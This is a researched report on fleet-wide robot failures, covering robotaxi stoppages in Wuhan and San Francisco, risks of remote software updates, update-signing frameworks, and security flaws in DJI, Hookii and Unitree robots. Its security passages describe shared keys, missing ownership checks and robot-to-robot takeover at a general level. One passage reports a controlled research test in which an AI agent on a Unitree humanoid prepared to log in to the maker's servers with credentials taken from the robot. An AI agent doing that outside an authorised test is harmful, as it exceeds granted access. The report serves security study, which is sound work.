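Passengers could open the doors, but many didn't want to step out into heavy traffic, and some were stuck for nearly two hours. TechNode reports that the emergency buttons in the cars failed and the customer hotline was busy, so passengers called the police. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road. About 30 minutes later, a recorded message gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded. Police and Apollo Go staff went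 from car to car and had everyone out by the early hours of 1 April.

The police's preliminary finding of a "system failure" could mean a crashed server, a lost mobile connection or a fault in the cars' own software. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the back end was more likely than a failure of the driving software. Analysts cited by TechNode suggested that either a problem with cloud communication or a flaw in the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop". Neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By August, Ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) was describing the event as a cloud failure, without saying how anyone had established that.

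The cloud theory is plausible. A shared cause is much more likely than a hundred separate breakdowns on one evening, and Lu's car could evidently still drive, since it later moved out of the way. But robotaxis can steer and brake without a connection, so a network or server failure doesn't explain why the cars stopped in traffic instead of at the roadside. Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over. The remedy also depends on the exact cause. A second mobile carrier would help if the network had failed, but not if Baidu's servers had. Cars that can reach the roadside by themselves would cause less trouble in either case.

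The stoppage soon affected the whole Chinese industry. On 14 April, three ministries called for self-inspections nationwide, Hu reports for the business site Bamboo Works. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), so companies could not add robotaxis, start test projects or expand to new cities. Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. The national review ended in late June, and by late July some cities had begun to issue permits again. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

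Baidu took longer to recover. Wuhan residents saw its cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers. On 3 August, Ifeng reported that passengers could book rides in three of the city's districts. Apollo Go had provided 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, according to Hu. In the second quarter of 2026 it provided about 1 million, a drop of about 70%, according to the transcript of an investor call by Baidu (2026). Baidu attributed the lower volume to "operational adjustments" in some Chinese cities "due to regulatory considerations". The months of restrictions probably cost the company far more than the stoppage itself.

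The Wuhan stoppage may also have lasting legal effects. In August 2026, the Chinese authorities proposed road safety legislation with specific duties for automated vehicles and their manufacturers, and OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) links the proposal to the stoppage.

### Stuck after the fireworks

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco, though the trouble apparently began without any software or server failure. Crowds had come to watch fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic, and the cars got caught among people trying to leave through the Presidio, a park next to the bridge (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Some cars ran out of charge, as Popa (2026) also notes in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, and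 tow trucks had to remove some of the stranded cars.

Robotaxis in a fleet are prone to stopping together because a taxi company sends its cars where the customers are, so a big event can gather much of a city's fleet in the place with the worst traffic. An electric car in a traffic jam keeps using power for its computers and air conditioning, so several cars that have been stuck for hours may run low on charge at about the same time.

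Many people in the area also lost phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a robotaxi without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen agents can't free 100 cars at once even when the connection works. It isn't known whether Waymo's cars lost their connection too.

It is also unclear how much the robotaxis added to the congestion. Waymo said that extreme traffic had disrupted "several" of its vehicles. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that immobilized cars had blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill. Uber also blamed Waymo, but the two companies compete for passengers in many places. A closed bridge and a large crowd would have caused long delays anyway.

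Lurie asked the state to require companies to prove they can handle such situations before deploying cars in them. Waymo had told the city in March that it was improving its driving system, its hotline training and how it prioritized problems. Those changes were a response to the blackout, and handling dark traffic lights better does not help a car with an empty battery.

### When is it safe to stop?

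The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE J3016, the standard that sorts automated driving into levels from 0 to 5. It means a stable stop by a vehicle that can't continue. A level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when it reaches its limits, but a level 4 vehicle has to reach the minimal risk condition without human help, which is why the idea is important for driverless cars.

Stopping usually makes sense for a single car on a city street, because a stationary car won't run into a pedestrian and a remote agent has time to look at the situation. Requiring cars to keep driving in unclear situations would probably cause more crashes.

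Where a car stops matters, even when only one car is involved. A car that stops in the fast lane of an elevated road is less likely to hit something but more likely to be hit. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should add a "floor" to the minimal risk condition, so that not every stop qualifies.

Whether Waymo's cars reached a minimal risk condition during the blackout is also debatable, since most had not given up their trips and were only waiting for an agent's answer. Smith argues that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better description. On that view, the agents were part of what made the cars driverless, so a shortage of agents was a failure of the driving system as well as of customer service.

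Stopping makes sense if traffic can get past, an agent will answer soon and a crew can reach the car. None of this holds if many cars stop nearby for the same reason. The hundredth car to stop may follow the same rule as the first and face the same uncertainty at its own intersection, but by then the street next to it may be the only one a fire engine can still use. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads.

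A floor like the one Smith proposes would help, because a hundred cars at the roadside obstruct much less than a hundred cars in traffic lanes. It wouldn't help where there is no free roadside, as may have been the case in the July crowds. The company could also coordinate the stops. Its back end tracks the cars' locations, so it could send them to different side streets and move the ones that block others first. Separate machines couldn't do this, but it needs a working connection, and the Wuhan cars may have stopped because they had lost theirs.

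The remaining option is for people on the spot to move the cars. San Francisco's transport agency argues that cars which police and firefighters can't move without towing could do much more harm in a large-scale failure. SFTWA, a taxi workers' group whose members compete with robotaxis, quotes this argument with approval. But police officers can't direct traffic during a blackout while they are moving robotaxis, and the city and Waymo agree that the company relies too much on first responders to move its cars. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that allow for lost communications and for more stopped cars than remote agents and retrieval crews can handle.

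## What can one remote update do to a whole fleet?

A remote update can give every robot in a fleet the same new fault, or remove a fault that all of them already have. Driving software that Waymo released in August 2025 made its robotaxis pull away too early from stopped school buses, and in November the company replaced the software in all 3,067 affected cars.

Updates can do harm in three ways. Engineers can make a mistake. An intruder can steal the signing key or corrupt the build system (the computers that turn the engineers' code into finished software) to make the fleet accept software that the company never approved. Finally, the company can deliberately change its robots' behavior, and the new behavior can work as designed but cause trouble in field conditions that nobody assessed. A safeguard against one of these dangers may do nothing about the others. For example, a signature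 check can block an intruder's software but not the company's own mistakes.

### From the build system to the robot

The build system combines the engineers' code with AI models and other suppliers' components into a single package. Colleagues usually review the code, but few people inspect the finished package, so malware on the build system can add code without anyone noticing. Intruders did this in 2020 to SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software. The company signed the corrupted releases as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. One of those customers, the security company FireEye, discovered the intrusion months later. A company can detect such tampering by building the same code on a second, separate system and comparing the results.

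The company then tests the update in simulation, on recorded sensor data and on a few of its own robots. Testers find only the faults that occur under the test conditions, and the testing tools can have faults too.

The company then signs the package. The signature depends on every byte, and each robot holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. If someone alters the package on its way to the robot, the check fails. To protect the signing key, a company can keep it in a device that makes signatures but never reveals the key, and log each use. An employee who compares the log with the list of releases can then spot a signature that nobody ordered. The log won't include signatures that a thief makes elsewhere with a copied key. In that case the first clue may be telemetry from a robot running an unknown version.

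A well-designed robot writes the new version to a second storage area, leaving the software it is using intact, and switches over at the next restart. If the new version fails to start, the robot goes back to the old one without needing a connection or a technician. Keeping the old copy also protects the robot if the power fails during installation. It does little against software that starts normally and then drives the robot badly, because nothing triggers the switch back.

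The restart has to wait for a suitable moment. A robotaxi needs its driving software in traffic, and a two-legged robot falls over if its balance control stops. Before restarting, the robot should be parked or supported, with nothing in its grip and enough charge to finish. The company also has to stagger the restarts, because if all the robots restart together, customers lose the whole service for a few minutes and the back end has to handle thousands of new connections at once.

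In a staged rollout, the company sends the update to a few robots first and compares them with the rest of the fleet. Its staff can see crashes, unexpected stops and requests for help in the telemetry. Customers, police officers and passers-by may notice bad behavior that the robot doesn't report as an error. If nothing looks wrong, the company widens the release in steps.

If something does look wrong, the company can order a rollback to the old version, but the new software may have converted stored data into a format that the old version can't read. Many devices also block older versions, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall a genuine version with a known weakness. The company can get around this by releasing the old code under a new version number, but a robot that has lost its connection won't receive it.

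### One bad file on 8.5 million computers

The best-known mass failure caused by an honest mistake in an update hit ordinary computers rather than robots. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs so deep inside Windows that a fault in it can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file with new patterns of suspicious activity for Falcon to detect. The file referred to a 21st item of data, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing item from memory outside its permitted range, and Windows crashed.

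CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights over the following days. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft.

CrowdStrike's checking tool had a bug and passed the faulty file. The company released new versions of the program in stages, but it sent these frequent data files to all customers at once, including those who had deliberately stayed on an older version of Falcon. Many computers then crashed at every restart before they could receive the correction, so staff had to delete the file by hand on each one. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were online again ten days later, according to CrowdStrike.

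Robots also receive maps and settings separately from their main software, sometimes by a faster route. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars the same day through weather-related controls and map changes, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its filing with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The fast response was valuable here, but a map error could spread just as fast. A second copy of the software might not help, because both copies could read the same bad map.

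### The school bus release

Waymo's cars have long had features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the older features had not caused this before. The fault came from the older features and the new predictions acting together, which makes it harder to find by reviewing the new code alone.

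Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September, its field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded too early. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send a correction outside its normal release schedule, and it updated the cars in steps from 5 to 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

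People outside the company noticed the problem too. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

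The correction may well have been insufficient. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November 2025 after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, since the rollout lasted until 17 November, but that can't explain the later cases. In November 2026, the regulator began to examine whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after Waymo finished the update, Claims Journal reports. Waymo replied that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). The update may have removed the cause Waymo had found but left others.

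### How many robots should get an update first?

Suppose that a new defect shows itself on average once in 100 robot-days, where a robot-day is one robot working for one day. If 30 robots get the update and the company watches them for two days, it observes 60 robot-days. Each passes without the defect with a probability of 0.99, so the chance of seeing the defect at least once is:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

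With 300 robots, the company observes 600 robot-days, and the chance rises to 99.8%. Rarer defects need far more observation:

| Defect shows once in | 30 robots, 2 days | 300 robots, 2 days | 300 robots, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 robot-days | 45% | 99.8% | Practically 100% |
| 1,000 robot-days | 6% | 45% | 98.5% |
| 10,000 robot-days | 0.6% | 6% | 34% |

The school bus fault probably belongs near the bottom of the table. The fleet of about 3,000 cars received the 12 citations over 51 days, or roughly one per 13,000 car-days. A trial group of 300 cars would have needed about six weeks to receive one. The cars must have passed buses illegally more often than police cited them, so a company that checks its own recordings for this behavior could find it sooner. But a defect that appears once in 10,000 robot-days will often escape a trial group and then turn up within days in a fleet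 of 3,000, so it makes sense to keep watching closely after the last robot is updated.

These percentages are also optimistic, because they hold only if the company recognizes the defect the first time it appears. If staff recognize only half of the cases, the chance of catching the more common defect with 30 robots falls from 45% to 26%.

Routine failures can also hide a defect in an update. Suppose robots already stop unexpectedly 5 times in 100 robot-days, and the update raises this to 6. Over 600 robot-days, the company would expect 36 stops instead of 30. Such a count typically varies up or down by five or six by chance, so the company could easily mistake the increase for bad luck.

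The calculation doesn't work for some faults, because it assumes that each robot-day is an independent chance to see the defect. If a city has one large blackout a year, the chance that it falls within a two-day trial there is about 0.5%, whether the trial has 30 robots or 300. A trial in June can't reveal a fault that appears only on 29 February. A trial will also miss a fault that depends on a rare place, such as a tunnel with an unusual layout, unless one of its robots goes there.

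Other faults depend on the size of the fleet. An update that makes each robot contact the back end more often may cause no trouble with 300 robots but overload the servers with 3,000.

Engineers can deliberately create some of these conditions by setting a robot's clock forward, simulating a blackout or sending artificial traffic to the servers. These tests work only for triggers that somebody has thought of, and only at a realistic scale. Waymo's practice of having cars confirm dark traffic lights with an agent had worked in smaller outages before it caused a backlog during a larger one in San Francisco.

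### Changes that work as designed

Waymo responded to that backlog by having its cars ask for confirmation less often during blackouts, a deliberate change in behavior that is hard to assess in advance. If it works as designed, the cars will wait less and the telemetry will look better, even if they cross some intersections where an agent would have told them to wait. A staged rollout on ordinary days can't show whether the change makes blackouts safer, and a rollback rule based on errors would never take effect because these crossings wouldn't count as errors.

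A change in priorities can also affect more than the case that prompted it. In May 2026, Waymo's cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes, partly because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The correction gave construction zones more weight, which should help near cones. But it may also change what a car does whenever it has to choose between a construction zone and something else, including in situations the engineers did not consider.

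A company can run new driving software in the background while the old version steers the car, then compare the two. This reveals many differences at no risk to the public, but it can't show how other drivers would react to the new behavior. To find that out, the company has to let the new software drive on real roads, perhaps with a safety driver, and decide beforehand which results would count as worse. In some countries, the authorities also have to approve certain software changes.

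### Dividing the power to sign

If a company has only one signing key, a thief who copies it can produce software that every robot will accept. Recovery is also awkward, because the company must tell its robots to stop trusting the old key, and they can verify that message only with the same key.

The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for secure software updates, therefore divides the authority among four roles with separate keys:

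- Root keys determine which keys are valid for the other roles. Several people keep them offline, and a minimum number, such as three out of five, must sign any change.
- Targets keys sign the list of approved files, with a digital fingerprint of each file.
- The snapshot key signs a record of which lists belong together, so that nobody can mix old lists with new ones.
- The timestamp key signs a short-lived notice of the latest snapshot, so that a robot can tell when its information is out of date.

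A thief with the timestamp key alone can hide new updates from the robots for a while but can't add any software. To add software, the thief would also need the snapshot and targets keys, or enough of the root keys to replace them. If the company discovers that a non-root key has been stolen, the holders of the root keys can revoke that key and replace it.

Uptane adapts this design to cars, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute introduced it in 2017. It would also suit humanoid robots, which have separate computers for motors, battery and sensors. Uptane uses two sources of signed information. The image repository lists all the software that the manufacturer has approved, and its most important keys stay offline. The director selects which versions each car should install,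 based on what the car reports it already has. Because the director must respond to each car automatically, its keys are usually online, where an intruder can reach them more easily.

The car's main computer accepts an update only if the two sources agree. An intruder who takes over the director can withhold updates or choose a bad combination of genuine versions, but can't make the main computer accept new malicious software. The car's simplest computers are less protected because they may check only the director's signature and rely on the main computer for the rest.

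Neither framework detects faulty or malicious code in a signed release. If engineers approve a faulty release, or an intruder corrupts the build system before anyone signs, every signature will be genuine. Uptane would have delivered the school bus release correctly to every car, and it would not have stopped an attack like the one on SolarWinds.

In *SoK*, a survey of research on humanoid security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) list remote update channels among the features that expose humanoids to attack. They also note that nobody had publicly documented a major cyberattack on humanoids, so a malicious fleet-wide update to these robots was still a danger that researchers had warned about but not observed.

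### How quickly have Waymo's recalls fixed its cars?

In American law, a recall is a formal process for correcting a safety defect, and it doesn't require bringing the vehicles in. The recall date is a poor guide to when the cars became safer. In May 2025, for instance, Waymo recalled software older than a November 2024 release in 1,212 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The dates of the first known event and of the finished update are more informative.

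| Defect | Cars | First known event | First restriction on driving | Software correction in all cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving stopped school buses too early | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | None reported | 17 November 2025, after 56 days |
| Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development on 6 May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | After a review that began on 20 April | 29 June 2026, after 79 days |
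| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October or early November 2026 | Mid-November 2026 | Still in development in late November 2026 |
| Misjudging police hand signals | 4,488 | Not known | None reported | 6 November 2026; total time not known |

The construction zone recall covered nearly 4,000 cars and has the most detailed history. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

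Seven Waymo cars made a similar mistake in one day because they shared a defect, and the remedy could also reach them all. An ordinary carmaker has to find the owners and persuade them to bring in their cars or accept an update, and some never do. Waymo owned every affected car and knew which software each one had.

However, technicians might have installed the construction zone correction by hand about as quickly as Waymo did remotely. The remote installation took 13 days because Waymo widened the release gradually, and robotaxis return to depots anyway. Most of the 79 days went into recognizing the problem and developing a solution. Central control mattered more for the interim restrictions, which could keep the whole fleet off dangerous roads before new software was ready.

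Remote updates matter more for robots in people's homes, because no technician sees them regularly and many owners would never install a fix themselves. A ban on updates could leave known weaknesses in these robots unfixed, which is presumably one reason for the American waiver that allows updates to foreign robots.

Waymo's cars still had trouble on freeways after the June correction. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In another incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall, though it reported no collisions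 or injuries from the closed-lane events (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The whole fleet had received the June correction, so every car shared any gap in it.

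## How many robots can one intruder reach?

An intruder may reach one robot or every robot a company has connected, depending on where the flaw is and what the robots share. In February 2026, a man in Barcelona found that his own robot vacuum's login gave him access to data from thousands of other people's devices. By contrast, an attacker could use a flaw in a window-cleaning robot to make it fall off the glass, but would have to be near each robot to do so.

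### From one robot to the whole fleet

An intruder needs physical access to exploit some flaws. Unitree's G1 humanoid, for example, has exposed test connectors inside its body, as Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) note in *Cybersecurity AI*, a short brief on the robot's security. An intruder who opens the casing can plug into that robot, but has to repeat the process for each additional one. At ten minutes per robot, 6,700 robots would take about 47 days of nonstop work, not counting travel.

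An attacker can exploit a flaw in a robot's wireless connection from nearby, without touching the robot. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026), a study of three consumer robots, found that the HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner accepts commands from any device in Bluetooth range. The researchers made it move and spray water. They conclude that an attacker could also switch off the suction that holds it to the window, from up to about 70 meters away according to the radio module's data sheet. Every robot of this model may have the flaw, but an attacker would still have to go to each building.

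If every robot has the same password or key, an intruder can skip part of that work by buying one robot, taking it apart and learning the secret for all of them. The intruder still needs a route to the other robots. If the secret works only over Bluetooth, the intruder must still get close to each robot, but if it works over the internet, the intruder may be able to reach the whole fleet from one place. A stolen signing key is also a secret of this kind.

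An intruder can reach the most robots through the back end because it already has an open connection to every robot that is online. The intruder doesn't have to find the robots or get past home firewalls. To prevent this, the server has to check both who is logging in and which robots that person may use. Companies sometimes do the first check correctly but omit the second.

### The same login in every lawnmower

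Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues extracted a login from one Hookii Neomow, a robot lawnmower with a camera and a laser scanner, and found that the whole fleet used the same login. It gave them access to the poorly protected server that relays the mowers' telemetry and commands. They could see 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

The study shows that an intruder could send commands across the fleet, but it doesn't show how the mowers would have responded. It doesn't describe making a stranger's mower move, and its human operators intervened for safety when tests reached a company's cloud. A safety sensor, for example, might have kept the blades from starting. The fleet may also be larger than 267 mowers, since that count includes only those connected at the time.

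The researchers' mower also had a privacy problem. It sent its location every 30 seconds without encryption, and it had stored camera images and a 3D map of the property. An owner could not have solved this by disconnecting the mower from the home WiFi, because it had its own mobile connection.

### Thousands of vacuum cleaners

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a vacation rental company, wanted to steer his new robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. The vacuum was a Romo, made by the Chinese drone maker DJI. Azdoufal used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to work out how the Romo communicated with DJI's servers, then built an app that logged in with his own robot's access token. The servers verified that he was a customer but didn't check whether the robots he asked about were his.

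Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a repost of The Verge's report, describes a live demonstration in which Azdoufal's laptop cataloged 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. The device total exceeded 10,000 when it included DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. The messages included serial numbers, the rooms the vacuums were cleaning and the obstacles they had met. Azdoufal needed only the serial number of a Romo that a Verge journalist was reviewing to see that it was in the living room with 80% of its charge left. He also obtained an accurate floor plan of the journalist's home.

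Azdoufal says he could also steer other people's vacuums and use their cameras and microphones, and that he tested this with a friend. The Verge couldn't confirm this with its review vacuum because DJI had restricted the access before the demonstration, but its reporter saw Azdoufal open his own vacuum's video without the security PIN. News accounts such as *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) present access to live cameras across the fleet as fact. The evidence for exposed telemetry and floor plans is stronger, though DJI conceded that the flaw could in theory have exposed live video.

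About half an hour before thousands of vacuums appeared on Azdoufal's map, DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the issue. The company later said its first patch, on 8 February, had not reached all its servers and that it completed a second on 10 February. Owners did not have to install anything. By the next morning, Azdoufal could no longer reach any robots, including his own.

DJI says its staff had already found the flaw in late January, but Azdoufal doubts this. The company told The Verge that nearly all the access it identified came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI's post *Security and Continuous Improvement* doesn't mention the exceptions and reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. It also lists three security certifications that the Romo already had.

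DJI also stressed that the vacuums had always encrypted their connection to the servers. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages in transit, but it didn't stop Azdoufal because he was logged in as a customer.

DJI had fixed the PIN flaw by late February and was planning a broader upgrade, according to DroneXL (2026). It also paid one researcher $30,000 for a single discovery. In September it launched a second generation of the vacuum with an emphasis on privacy (Campbell, 2026).

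Some other vacuum makers have had similar trouble. In 2025, South Korean government agencies reported flaws that could expose camera feeds or photos from models by Dreame, Ecovacs and Narwal. Samsung's and LG's vacuums scored well in the same tests, so a connected vacuum doesn't have to be this easy to break into.

### Humanoids with the same keys

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several Unitree robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that owners use Bluetooth to give a new robot its WiFi settings, and that the G1 and H1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2 all used the same encryption keys for this step. Anyone nearby who had the keys could take full control of the robot's computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, a public record of the flaw, lists one firmware version for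 both humanoids and another for both four-legged robots, so models with different bodies apparently share much of their software.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May. They told IEEE Spectrum that the company stopped responding in July. On 29 September, nine days after the flaw became public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future".

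At the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg in December 2025, three researchers presented more flaws, which gave them several ways to take over Unitree's robots. A fault in the cloud management service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet, according to the talk's abstract, published by the Chaos Computer Club. The radio link between the G1 and its handheld controller also had no encryption. Unitree responded that only the next generation of hardware could close this gap, according to heise online's *39C3*.

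The researchers also say that more than 50,000 G1s have been sold, which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's estimate that 16,000 humanoids of all brands were installed in 2025. The cloud flaw may therefore have exposed far fewer robots than the researchers' figure suggests.

The evidence of physical danger is clearer. Qu Shipei, one of the three researchers and an employee of the security company Darknavy, gave a reporter a demonstration with a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist on Qu's command, according to Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*.

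In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published another way into the G1 over Bluetooth. Each robot now had its own key, which should have limited the damage from a stolen key, but the individual keys offered little protection. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Unitree's cloud would unlock the key of any nearby G1 for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot.

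| Flaw in Unitree's robots | Reach | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth setup with shared keys (September 2025) | Several models, within Bluetooth range | Unitree said it had completed most fixes and would send them out |
| Link to the handheld controller (December 2025) | G1 robots within radio range | Only in the next hardware generation |
| Cloud management (December 2025) | Any G1 connected to the internet | Not reported |
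| Bluetooth combined with the cloud's missing ownership check (August 2026) | Any G1 within Bluetooth range | Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026; no confirmed firmware fix for the Bluetooth faults by late August |

Unitree handled the 2026 report much better than the one in 2025. It fixed the cloud flaw within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, and he praised its cooperation. The fix protected every G1 from strangers at once, without new firmware. The remaining flaws are in the robots themselves, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no firmware release that owners could rely on to fix them.

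### Can one robot infect the next?

An intruder who exploits a Bluetooth flaw in one robot might use that robot to attack others nearby, and those to attack more. Makris and Finisterre said in September 2025 that a flaw they had found allowed this. They inferred it from how the flaw worked, since the only attack they published restarted a single robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* noted that actual spread would depend on how owners had configured and updated their robots.

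Researchers have since demonstrated the first step. At GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, Darknavy hijacked a humanoid robot with spoken commands, then used that robot's short-range radio to take over a second robot that had no network connection. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hacked Just Through Spoken Commands* (December 2025) reports that this took minutes. In 2026, Laflamme tested his own technique on two G1s in one room. The researchers controlled both tests, and neither account describes an attack spreading to a third robot.

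Whether such an attack would keep spreading depends on R, the average number of further robots that each infected robot takes over. If R is below 1, the attack dies out, and the average total number of infected robots, including the first, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If each infected robot infects R others on average, an infection that starts with one robot reaches an average total of 2 robots when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the infection can grow until few vulnerable robots remain within range. A humanoid in a private home may have no other humanoid within Bluetooth range, in which case R is zero. In a warehouse where each robot comes near 30 others and one in ten attempts to infect them succeeds, R starts at about 3, and most of the robots could soon be infected.

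Such an outbreak would still tend to stay within one warehouse. To reach another city, the intruder would need someone to transport an infected robot, or a second flaw that works over the internet. This kind of spread is therefore a bigger concern for sites with many identical robots than for individual owners, whose greater risk is an attack through the back end.

An infected robot might also give an intruder a way into the company's servers, because they already recognize the robot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested part of this by running an AI agent on a Unitree G1. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared to log in to Unitree's servers with credentials taken from the robot. The servers rejected anonymous logins, and the researchers chose not to try the credentials for ethical reasons, so the test doesn't show whether the agent could have got in.

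### What did the G1 send to its servers?

The longer report by Mayoral-Vilches lists sound and images among the data that the G1 sent to outside servers, but the details in the brief from the same month support this less strongly than the list suggests. Ten minutes of recorded traffic contained information about the machine's state: battery readings, the robot's orientation, the force and temperature of its joints, the load on its computer and a list of running services. The robot also had internal microphone and camera channels and software for streaming video to the cloud, but the brief says that a limited inspection could not confirm that anyone was using these for surveillance.

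The brief also doesn't explain a large difference between its data rates. It describes messages of about 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes, an average of roughly 0.12 kilobits per second, but gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection, more than 8,000 times as much. The higher figure could be a short burst, a measuring error, or traffic that the researchers did not decode. That rate would be enough for compressed video. Owners can legitimately complain that the G1 sends even its own state without telling them, but the recording doesn't show that it was spying on anyone.

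A table in the brief lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, but the text describes keys that Unitree had built into the firmware and shared across all units. The table also compares the robot with an "industry average" without specifying which robots that average covers.

Mayoral-Vilches also has a commercial interest in the subject. Alias Robotics, the company he founded, sells protection for robots, and both the brief and the consumer-robot study conclude that robots need AI-powered defenses of the kind the company develops. Much of the other research comes from the same few people. Finisterre helped find the 2025 Unitree flaw, co-wrote the brief and commented on the DJI case for The Verge, and Laflamme co-wrote the consumer-robot study.

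None of this makes the main findings wrong. Unitree acknowledged flaws in its robots, and DJI acknowledged the fault in its servers. Darknavy, a separate company, also found serious weaknesses in the G1. But the claims about secret surveillance and robots as weapons deserve more skepticism than the finding that the robots shared keys.

### How AI changes the cost of finding flaws

Azdoufal is not a security professional, and without an AI tool he might never have reached DJI's servers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to measure this kind of help. They gave CAI, Alias Robotics' AI tool for security testing, only the product names of the Hookii mower, the HOBOT window cleaner and the Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk. With people guiding the work, CAI found 38 flaws in about 7 hours. The researchers estimate that human experts would have needed 33 hours.

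The comparison is rough, since the researchers say their times are not controlled measurements. An outside team that tested the exoskeleton got similar results in about 5 hours, so human experts were also fast. The researchers write in the abstract that these discoveries would previously have taken "months", which doesn't fit their estimate of 33 hours of expert work.

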